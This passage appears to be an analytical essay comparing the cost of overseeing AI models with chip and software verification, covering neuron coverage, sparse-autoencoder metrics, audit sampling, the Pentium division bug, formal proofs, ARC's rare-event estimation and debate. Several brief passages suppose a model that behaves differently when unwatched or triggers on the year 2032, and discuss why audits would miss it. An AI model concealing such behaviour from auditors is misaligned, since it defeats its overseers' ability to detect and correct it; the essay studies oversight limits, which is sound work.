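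Later studies cast doubt on coverage metrics for neural networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of ordinary inputs in it that the network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that, among tests generated to raise neuron coverage, higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias toward certain outputs.

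The AND gate suggests why, since seeing a signal switch on does not show that it switches on at the right time. Concepts also overlap in a single neuron, so a tester who activates it through one concept learns nothing about the others.

### Reconstruction metrics for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are partly an attempt to find better units to count. Researchers usually judge them by how well they rebuild the model's activations. One measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

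variance unexplained = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the real activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than outputting the average every time.

The other common measure is the rise in the model's loss. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the real activation with the reconstruction partway through, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If it rises by 0.1, that probability has typically fallen by about 10%. This measure is arguably more useful, because a small error in the activation can greatly change the model's output.

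The two measures do not always agree. *Gemma Scope 2* reports a consistently larger rise in loss for autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, than for autoencoders on the outputs of individual components, although the variance unexplained was about the same for both. The paper adds that there is still no consensus on which metric to trust.

Neither measure shows whether anyone understands the features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding of features from six vision models. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. On the study's scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The autoencoder for SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, had the best reconstruction of the six, explaining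 about 90% of the variance, but its features scored only 71. The autoencoder for ViT-B, a plain image classifier, explained 72% of the variance, and its features scored 86. Six models are too few to establish that better reconstruction makes features harder to understand, but a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that people can understand the features.

People's confidence in their understanding was also unreliable. Participants who described features in words were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model whose features other participants were worst at locating. An auditor who counted a feature as explained once someone had confidently described it would overstate the coverage.

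The percentage of features explained also depends on which autoencoder produced them, so a laboratory that reported explaining 70% of a model's features would be describing 70% of one particular dictionary. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model, changing only the random starting point. Depending on the model, 50% to 84% of the original features had a counterpart in the second dictionary, even though the researchers matched two features if their directions were less than 60 degrees apart.

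Unlike a chip team's list of bins, an autoencoder gives researchers a sign that something is missing, because anything its dictionary fails to capture adds to the reconstruction error. They don't know what is missing or whether it matters, and *Gemma Scope 2* lists measuring this as an open problem.

### Sampling instead of covering everything

An auditor who cannot check everything can check a random sample. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot to see how large the sample had to be. They collected people's interpretability judgments on 80 neurons from DINOv2, and the average score was 0.556. They then randomly discarded some of the data 200 times for each design and recorded how much the average varied.

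| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all judgments | 0.029 |
| 30 neurons, all judgments | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all judgments | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 1 trial each | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, 1 image, 3 trials each | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, 10 images, 1 trial each | 0.008 |

The figure for 60 neurons makes sampling look more precise than it would be in a larger population, because the 60 come from a group of only 80. Any sample that includes three-quarters of a group will have an average close to the group's. The figures for 10 and 30 neurons imply that scores vary between neurons with a standard deviation of about 0.098. For a random sample of n neurons from a much larger population, the standard deviation of the average is 0.098/√n, which is 0.013 for 60 neurons. Reducing it to 0.006 would take about 300 neurons.

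Colin and colleagues concluded that testing more neurons (breadth) is better than testing each one more thoroughly (depth). The table is weak support for this, because 30 neurons with all their judgments gave a steadier average than 80 neurons with three trials on one image, which if anything favors depth. Their better argument is that the 80 neurons are themselves a small sample of the model, and testing them more thoroughly won't show what the rest are like.

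The formula 0.098/√n does not depend on the size of the model. If scores vary about as much in a larger model, 300 neurons are enough whether the model has ten thousand neurons or ten billion. The number of judgments needed to estimate an average therefore has a scaling exponent of about zero. The judgments can also be cheap. In the main study, Colin and colleagues tested about 5,900 features across the six models and paid some 440 participants $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 in all.

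Safety rarely depends on the average feature. Suppose an autoencoder has a million features and one of them represents something dangerous, such as a plan to behave differently when nobody is watching. A random sample of n features has an n/1,000,000 chance of including it, which is 0.03% for a sample of 300. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would need to examine 950,000 features, and would still have to recognize the dangerous one. With ten million features, the auditor would need to examine 9.5 million, so the work grows in proportion to the number of features. The dangerous feature would also have almost no effect on the average score, however carefully the auditor estimated it.

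A feature can also be rare because its trigger hardly ever appears in text. *Gemma Scope 2* computes its reconstruction metrics on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. If a feature activates once in 10 million tokens on average, it would be expected to appear 0.21 times in that text, and the chance that it never appears is e^(−0.21), or 81%. Even if it appeared once, and the autoencoder reconstructed it so badly that the loss on that token rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005.

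A sensible auditor would search the descriptions of features for worrying words, or look at which features are active while the model does something suspicious, rather than sample at random. *Gemma Scope 2* reports that features that were active less often were slightly easier to explain in an automated test, so rare features may be hard to find without being hard to understand. But a targeted search depends on the auditor's idea of what the danger looks like, just as functional coverage depends on the engineer's list.

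The choice of target can also exclude the features that matter most. In their main study, Colin and colleagues picked the three features that contributed most to the model's answer on each of 559 ordinary images. This method was reasonable for comparing models and covered between 7% and 26% of each dictionary, but it could not select features that stayed inactive on ordinary images.

### Cost ratios when coverage is unknown

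A laboratory that explains a smaller share of each larger model will underestimate the exponent relating oversight cost to training cost, possibly by a lot. Suppose it spends 5% of the cost of its final training run on oversight, then does the same for a model that costs ten times as much to train. Both costs have grown tenfold, so the exponent appears to be 1.

Now suppose the work explained 60% of the first model and only 20% of the second. If cost is proportional to the share explained, explaining 60% of the second model would have taken 15% of its training cost. Oversight cost would have grown thirtyfold while training cost grew tenfold, giving an exponent of log₁₀ 30, or about 1.5. The exponent would be higher if each additional percentage point costs more than the last, as it does for chips.

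Nobody can currently measure those shares, so the oversight ratio could stay constant whether understanding is holding steady or getting worse. A laboratory could make its cost figures more informative by also publishing how often its auditors find faults that researchers have implanted. That rate covers only the kinds of fault somebody thought to implant, but the total number of implanted faults is known.

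## How chip teams set and stop a verification budget

Chip teams cannot find every fault, so they have to decide how much checking to pay for and when to stop. They set the budget before most of the circuit exists and revise it as they find faults.

### Planning the work

Verification engineers start from the specification and list what the chip must do, how they will check each item and what result will count as a pass. The resulting verification plan also covers resources, priorities and success criteria, according to UT Austin's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018). Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* reports that Intel's team drew up its conditions for tape-out more than a year ahead, having learned from experience not to leave this until the last moment.

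The plan then has to become a budget for people, simulation licenses and machine time. Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, suggests starting with an imaginary design that has no bugs. The team would still have to build test environments, write tests, measure coverage and review code, and the price of all this is the baseline. Each real bug then sends the team around a loop in which engineers detect a failure, trace its cause, fix the design, rerun the tests and merge the fix. So

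verification cost = baseline + number of bugs × average cost of one loop

The baseline resembles work the team has done before, but the other two quantities are guesses. They also make up a large part of the total, since debugging took 47% of verification engineers' time in the 2022 survey, according to SemiWiki. If debugging takes 50% longer than planned, the whole verification effort takes almost a quarter longer.

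Early results are a poor guide to what remains. At first, tests expose bugs faster than engineers can trace them, but toward the end most of the effort goes into finding new bugs. Fixes also introduce new bugs. On the Pentium 4, 9.3% of the bugs that Intel analyzed came from changes to the design, usually ones meant to fix an earlier bug or a timing problem. Under a popular rule of thumb, the cost of fixing a bug rises tenfold at each later stage of a project. Albin traces the rule to software studies from the late 1970s and knows of no public data that support it for chips.

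### Watching the bugs arrive

Engineers change the design constantly, and any change can break something that used to work, so they keep rerunning their accumulated tests. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that one of these regression runs on a complex chip can include tens of thousands of tests and take thousands of processor-core hours. Companies often rent cloud machines for the rush before tape-out. Public figures for a large chip company's total verification compute are scarce.

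The team plots bugs found against simulation run. The curve is steep at first and flattens as bugs become harder to find. Malka and Ziv, in *Design Reliability*, studied such curves for two PowerPC designs in 1998. On the first processor, random tests found 719 bugs in 68 billion simulated clock cycles. The first 270 took only about 3% of those cycles, and later bugs took about 20 times as much simulation each, on average. On the second design, the rate of discovery rose again when engineers began to test a major new function. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the tests have stopped reaching anything new.

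Malka and Ziv used three standard models from software testing to predict the rest of the first processor's curve. The models predicted a total of 756 to 886 bugs by the time the team had simulated 120 billion cycles. Their predictions of the average gap between bugs varied much more, from 355 million to 4.3 billion cycles, and that gap matters more to a team deciding whether to stop. The model that best fitted the existing data predicted 71 new bugs over the next three months, and the team found 75, which is encouraging but is only one forecast for one processor.

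According to EE Times' *When Do You Tapeout?* (2001), Motorola's criteria for signing off on a design included 40 billion random cycles without a bug, completion of the planned tests, sufficient coverage, a falling rate of bug discovery and, last on the list, reaching a certain date.

If bugs turn up at random at a steady rate, forty billion cycles without one give 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 13 billion cycles, which a 1 GHz chip runs in 13 seconds. But customers would not see a failure every 13 seconds, because, as Malka and Ziv point out, test programs stress a chip much more than ordinary use does.

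### What another week is worth

In 1988 Dalal and Mallows published a formula for deciding when to stop testing software. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains it with a worked example. The formula uses four quantities:

- f is the cost of another day of testing, including the cost of releasing the product a day later.
- c is the saving from finding a bug before release instead of after it.
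- μ is the daily rate at which testing finds any given bug.
- R is the number of bugs that remain.

Another day of testing finds about μR bugs and saves cμR. The team should therefore continue while cμR is greater than f, and stop when R has fallen to f/(cμ). Nobody knows R, but the team can estimate it from k, the number of bugs found by day t. If each bug has a probability of e^(−μt) of surviving t days of testing, then

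R ≈ k / (e^(μt) − 1).

The worked example has 1,250 simulated bugs and a discovery rate of 2% a day. Finding a bug early saves the cost of a fifth of a day of testing. Under the rule, the team stops testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If finding a bug early saved the cost of a full day of testing, the team would test for about twice as long and leave about 50 bugs.

The rule also has a consequence for scaling. If the product starts with N bugs, the best stopping time is

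t = (1/μ) × ln(Nμc/f).

If a larger product has ten times as many bugs, each as easy to find as before, testing takes about 2.4 times as long in the example, so testing time grows as the number of bugs raised to an exponent of about 0.4. But if the team spreads the same daily effort over a product ten times larger, each bug may also become ten times harder to find. Testing then takes ten times as long as for the original product, and the exponent is 1. To predict its own exponent, an AI laboratory would need to know whether a fault takes longer to find in a larger model.

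For a chip, much of the saving comes from avoiding a respin. A respin can require a new set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit. SemiAnalysis estimates that a set costs about $40 million for 3-nanometer chips, compared with just over $1 million for the older 28-nanometer generation. Manufacturing takes another three to four months, according to Wong and colleagues. When Nvidia changed a mask for its Blackwell processors in 2024 to get more working chips, an analyst quoted by Fierce Sensors put the delay at about three months.

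As an illustration, suppose that a verification team costs $1 million a week, that a respin costs $40 million and takes 15 weeks, and that each week of delay costs the company D. Let p be the chance that another week of checking finds a fault that would otherwise force a respin. The week is worth paying for if

p × ($40 million + 15D) > $1 million + D.

D appears on both sides because another week of checking also delays the product. If delay costs nothing, the team should continue as long as p is above 2.5%. That threshold rises to 5.8% if delay costs $10 million a week, and to 6.6% if it costs $150 million a week, or about $2 billion over three months. The threshold never exceeds one in fifteen, or 6.7%, however much delay costs. A company in a hurry should therefore accept a greater risk of a respin than a company that can wait.

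The case for taping out is even stronger if the team already expects a respin for other reasons, because one more fault then adds little to the cost. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes a Synopsys executive who said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. So part of the recent fall in first-silicon success may come from companies choosing to pay for an early look at real silicon. The survey does not distinguish those companies from ones whose checking failed.

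Intel is trying to move in the other direction. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in 2026 that engineers would keep their jobs if a design needed one major revision, but not if it needed more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan stamps out chip bugs*. Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had gone through a dozen versions. A threat like this may make a respin worse for the engineers than for the company, so they will probably test longer, or design more cautiously, than is optimal under the formula.

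The formula does not include the cost of building the product. A team that follows it will end up with some ratio of checking to building, but has no reason to aim for a particular one. An expensive product may justify more checking because it has more faults or more harmful ones, but a high design cost alone does not justify it.

### The Pentium division fault

The respin calculation leaves out faults that reach customers. The best-known example is in the original Pentium, which Intel released in 1993. Its division circuit calculated answers a few bits at a time, looking up each step in a table with 2,048 entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. The circuit reached those entries so rarely that only about one in 9 billion values gave a wrong result.

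Intel's testing found the Pentium fault in May 1994, and Intel quietly corrected the design. In October, Professor Nicely, a number theorist, noticed errors in calculations with prime numbers and told the press after Intel's technical support dismissed his complaint. Intel then offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12, and a week later Intel agreed to replace the chips for everyone. Intel's 1994 annual report gives the cost as $475 million before tax, equal to 13% of the $3.55 billion Intel invested in research, development and capital that year. Seventy verification engineers at $200,000 each would cost $14 million a year, so $475 million would have paid for them for 34 years.

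It is debatable how much of that cost to blame on the fault itself. In an Intel presentation, *Verification as if your life depends on it*, Gerth (2001) blamed "lousy crisis management" but added that errors found after manufacture are extremely expensive anyway. Someone setting the Pentium's verification budget could hardly have estimated c, since it depended on how customers, journalists and IBM would react to an error that Intel considered trivial. With an AI model, much of the harm could also fall on people other than the developer, in which case a budget that minimized only the developer's losses would be too small.

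The cause of the fault is also in dispute. Intel said a script error had left out the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* reports that a microscope examination of the chip found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. If so, checking the circuit against that definition would have missed the mistake, and the team would have needed to check it against the rules of division.

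### Checking the Pentium 4

Intel was much more ambitious with the Pentium 4. The processor had 42 million transistors, took more than 1 million lines of code to describe and reused almost nothing from the implementation of earlier chips. Intel began with 10 verification engineers and hired about 60 more in 1997 and 1998, most of them new graduates. At one point, recruiting took up a quarter of the team's effort.

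Detailed design began in late 1996, and the chip taped out in December 1999. By then Intel had recorded 7,855 bugs, almost 5,000 of them found by the verification team. Bentley gives this breakdown of how they came to light:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Simulating one section of the chip | 3,411 |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal proof and other methods | 492 |

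Simulating a single section let engineers start before the rest of the chip was ready and create precise situations that were hard to trigger from outside the whole processor.

Several thousand computers ran the simulations day and night, at over 90% of their capacity. Late in the project, a typical machine simulated the whole chip at only 3 to 5 cycles per second. Intel simulated 238 billion cycles in total over three years. A 1 GHz processor would run that many in about four minutes (Bentley writes two). The Pentium 4 went on sale at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz, so a customer's computer could run them in under three minutes.

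The team was also far from complete coverage when it taped out. Its tests had reached almost 90% of about 2.5 million conditions inside individual units, but only 75% of more than 250,000 conditions involving several units. That left at least 60,000 of the multi-unit conditions untested, although some may have been impossible. Another check showed that the main suite of 12,000 tests exercised less than 10% of the paths through the microcode, the low-level programs built into the processor. The test writers had avoided slow operations to save simulation time. When the team added these operations to the tests, it found several more bugs.

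The first chips nevertheless worked well enough to run operating systems and applications. Intel approved the processor for production ten months after tape-out, a company record for a new design of this kind. The remaining checks went much faster on real chips, which again suggests that longer simulation would not always have been the best use of time.

But the number of bugs was growing quickly. In *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, Schubert counts 800 bugs found before manufacture for the Pentium, 2,240 for the Pentium Pro and 7,855 for the Pentium 4, and projects 25,000 for the next generation. If each bug had taken the same amount of work, Intel would have needed about three times as much debugging labor for each generation as for the one before.

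### How teams have limited the growth of labor

The most direct way to avoid verification work is to reuse designs that have already been checked. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the code in most large chips is written for that chip. The rest comes from earlier products or from suppliers that have already verified it. On the Pentium 4, Intel reused many of the Pentium Pro's microcode algorithms, and microcode's share of all bugs fell from over 30% to under 14%. But total bugs rose 3.5-fold, so reuse slowed the growth in work but may not have reduced it. The number of microcode bugs may have risen from around 700 to as many as 1,100.

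Teams can also reuse the checks. Schubert describes a proof about the Pentium 4's memory unit that originally took about 12 person-quarters (three years of one person's work). Redoing it with a better tool for a later version of the chip took 5 person-quarters, and adapting it to another version took 1.5. Reusing checks may be more relevant to AI than reusing parts, because an auditor can run an old test on a new model even if training has changed every weight.

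Emulators let the same engineers run far more tests. They reach about 50 million cycles per second, roughly a thousand times the speed of software simulation, according to Wong and colleagues, and the largest can hold designs of up to 48 billion gates. At that speed, one emulator would need about 80 minutes to run as many cycles as Intel simulated for the entire Pentium 4 project. But engineers can still miss rare faults even with emulation. Slides from the Hot Chips conference show that Intel planned to emulate the original Pentium at hundreds of thousands of cycles per second, and the division fault still reached customers.

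Formal tools are better suited to such faults because a proof covers every input at once. On the Pentium 4, they exposed a multiplication error that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. Even if every cycle Intel simulated had been a random multiplication, the chance of triggering the error would have been about one in two billion. Bentley thought the team's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of the more than 100 bugs that formal tools found. These tools could not handle the whole chip, so Intel used them mainly on arithmetic and other areas where serious bugs had escaped before.

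Engineers have also automated the writing of tests. They specify which inputs are legal, and software generates millions of random combinations within those limits. This saves labor but uses more machine time. Random simulation found all 955 bugs in Malka and Ziv's data.

Chip teams usually check test results automatically, using software that compares them with the output of a reference model, a separate program that calculates what the chip should do with each input. An AI auditor can generate prompts as easily as a chip team generates test inputs, but no reference model exists for most prompts, so a person or another AI model has to judge the answers.

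## Theory and formal proof: how the length of an explanation grows

The formal tools Intel used on the Pentium 4 could not handle the whole chip, and neural networks pose the same difficulty. How fast the work grows with the size of the network depends on what someone wants to prove, how precise the answer must be, and how much they already know about it.

### Worst cases

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). If an auditor knew which units were on and which were off, the rest would be ordinary linear algebra. But a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether such a network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. A method that solved this quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands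 of other problems for which decades of research have found no fast method, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Explaining a single answer can be even harder. One kind of explanation is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other values are. Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that a computer can find this set quickly for a linear model. For networks with several layers, the problem is probably harder than NP-complete problems.

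Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behavior. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable, and that settling for an approximate answer often doesn't help. Some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

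These theorems are about the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier. Katz and colleagues also gave the name Reluplex to the program they built. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports that the program can often avoid considering a unit's on and off cases separately. It proved properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks had 300 ReLUs each, and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Success with 300 units is weak evidence about models with millions, though. If the effort did grow exponentially, it would have no fixed scaling exponent, and the oversight ratio would rise faster and faster.

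### Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

An auditor who knows how a network works may be able to skip most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny language models, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

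The researchers first worked out the mechanism. Each model has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. Raising a number by 1 makes its weight about 3.4 times as large, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

They then wrote proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given figure. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

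A shorter proof uses the fact that if a model with this design is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more varied ones with the same largest and last numbers. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other smaller than the largest. The proof also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, so it needn't check each order separately.

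Take the sequences whose largest number is 10. There are 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641 of them. The simple cases are:

- If the last number is 10, the other three places hold up to three copies of one smaller number, and 10s otherwise. That makes 1 + 3 × 10 = 31 cases.
- If the last number is one of the ten smaller ones, at least one of the other places must hold a 10, which leaves room for at most two copies. That makes 10 × (1 + 2 × 10) = 210 cases.

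So 241 cases replace 4,641 sequences. When the largest number is m, there are 1 + 4m + 2m² cases. Summing this for m from 0 to 63 gives 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than the full list of sequences. The reduction grows quickly with sequence length. For sequences of ten numbers instead of four, the full list is 69 billion times as long, with about 10¹⁸ entries, while the number of simple cases rises only about fourfold, to 702,976.

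Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the number of possible tokens, here 64). They also wrote 100 sub-cubic proofs, which replace some parts of the calculation with worst-case values to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The table gives typical results.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
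|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified further | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is a good tradeoff, since it needs about 4 million times fewer operations and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Most of that reduction in operations comes from calculating shared intermediate results only once, in addition to the reduction from having fewer cases. The sub-cubic proofs are a worse tradeoff at this size, because they reduce the operations by only another factor of 16 and the guarantee falls to 70% or less. They would matter more for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an algorithm that checks every combination of three tokens has 50,000 times as many cases as one that checks every pair.

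The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on descriptions of the model that are slightly wrong. One description treats the table of attention scores as a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so the description is very accurate. Proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for models that fitted the description more closely.

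Small errors became a serious problem when the researchers simplified more parts at once. The attention table is the product of several matrices. The researchers simplified each matrix separately, then assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

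A calculation shows why this should get worse with size. Suppose a model has 100 unexplained errors of size 0.01, and the total error is their sum. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. With a million such errors, the typical total is 10 and the worst case is 10,000. The ratio of the worst case to the typical total grows with the square root of the number of errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why a network's errors don't accumulate. If so, a worst-case proof about a large model would have to be long, however well people understood the model's main mechanisms.

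Their models also lacked the layers of ReLU-like units that do much of the computation in ordinary language models. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to small networks with one such layer, trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. For the main group studied, the proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This speedup is much smaller than the one for models that find the largest number, and the networks are still tiny.

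### An explanation for no more than the cost of training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has given up worst-case proof in favor of estimates. It wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even when the behavior is too rare to show up in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

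ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how an explanation could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An auditor running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million runs in total, though the estimates would be rough because each condition would occur only about once.

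The auditor has to be right that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the auditor's estimate. In ARC's scheme, a written explanation of the network's structure would have to supply this sort of information to an algorithm, which would then estimate the probability. The explanation could be as large as the network, and people might not be able to read it.

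The version of ARC's target most relevant to compute has two parts. First, finding the explanation should take at most a constant factor more time than training took. Second, the algorithm that uses the explanation should be at least as accurate, on average, as random sampling with the same compute. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, but doesn't require this in general because some of a network's behavior may be effectively random, and running the network would be the only way to learn about that behavior.

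If ARC succeeded, the scaling exponent relative to the final training run would be at most 1. ARC gives the example of an explanation that takes as long to find as the network took to train, which is an oversight ratio of 100%. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but a laboratory might disagree if a competitor was skipping the work. The 100% excludes the computation needed to use the explanation, which an auditor would have to repeat for each new question.

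The results so far are for much simpler objects than language models. In 2025 ARC found methods that compete with sampling on several problems involving random mathematical objects. It also made partial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

In 2026 ARC published a stronger result on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that never runs the network. It starts from the known statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses the weights to estimate these statistics after each layer. For a network n units wide, it reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, once the network is wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It could sometimes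 estimate a probability a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much compute as N random runs.

This is evidence that reading the weights can take less compute than testing. But the algorithm's compute grows faster with depth than sampling's does, and it often takes longer in practice because ARC has not optimized it for the hardware. More importantly, a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates complicated relationships between units, which the algorithm ignores but an auditor cares about. In Hilton's tests on small trained transformers with one to four layers, methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger a rare output did better than methods that extrapolated from typical activations.

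An ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 overview that the organization did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding learned structure and using it in an estimate. He added that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

The overview also discusses obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. Nobody has shown that training scrambles a model in this way, but if it did, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Under this approach, a laboratory would have to start the explanation along with the training run, and an outside auditor who received only the finished weights would be too late.

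### Letting a weak checker verify a long computation

ARC does not require that anyone can verify the explanation. It expects that verification could multiply the running time by the number of parameters, making it impractically long. Research on interactive proofs, in which a checker questions the parties that did the computation, shows that checking can take far less time in some circumstances.

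Suppose two programs give different results for the same long calculation. The checker asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the two states differ, the first error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. The checker keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step is left, then carries out that step to see which program is right. A calculation with 10²⁶ steps takes about 87 rounds, and one a hundred times longer takes only seven more.

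Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed applying this idea to AI in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each points out flaws in the other's case. In theory, with perfect debaters, the judge can reach correct answers to questions far too hard to answer alone. But the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of compute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater's work stays manageable even if the dishonest one has vastly more compute.

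These guarantees assume that at least one debater argues honestly and can find the decisive flaw, that the question breaks down into small steps, and that the judge decides each step correctly. A model's calculations break down this way, so debate could confirm that a model computed its output correctly from its weights, but auditors rarely doubt this. Nobody knows how to break down the question of whether a model would betray its users into such steps. The debaters also still have to do the underlying investigation, which could take a lot of compute, so debate mainly saves the scarce labor of trusted people.

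### What software proofs have cost

Software engineers have spent decades proving things about large, complicated objects, and they have recorded how much effort it took. They use proof assistants such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean, which are programs that check every step of a proof and reject any that does not follow. Checking a proof takes little effort compared with finding one.

The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing it, and by 2009 they had proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser complains in the microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that people often misuse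 this figure. About 9 of the 20 years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, leaving 11 for seL4 itself. The proof therefore took five times as much labor as the kernel, or nine times counting the tools and libraries. The team thought it could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years, which would bring the ratio below three.

Small changes could take a lot of work to verify again. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel.

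Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analyzed 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015). They measured the size of a statement by the number of different definitions it depends on. Proof length grew roughly with the square of this number, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. Heiser finds this intuitive because any part of a program may affect any other part, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts.

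Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, combine this with two other patterns in seL4. The labor a proof takes is proportional to its length, and the size of a specification is proportional to the size of the code. Together these suggest that

proof labor ∝ (code size)²

If the cost of writing the code is proportional to its size, the scaling exponent is 2, and a program ten times larger has an oversight ratio ten times higher. The exponent for labor in chip verification is much lower, at about 1.

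The evidence for an exponent of 2 is weaker than the formula suggests. The three patterns come from different measurements, and the size of an individual statement differs from the size of a whole specification. The quadratic pattern was also much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Other researchers examined about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software proofs were among the best fits.

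Dividing a program into independent modules can lower the exponent. If a specification of size S splits into k equal modules, the cost of proving them all is proportional to

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

If larger programs have more modules of the same size, k grows in proportion to S and the exponent falls to 1, not counting the work of proving that the modules fit together. Heiser, who presents this argument, doubts that dividing the proof into modules would have helped much with seL4, where almost everything connects to everything else. Language models may be more like seL4 in this respect, since every layer reads from and adds to the same running total.

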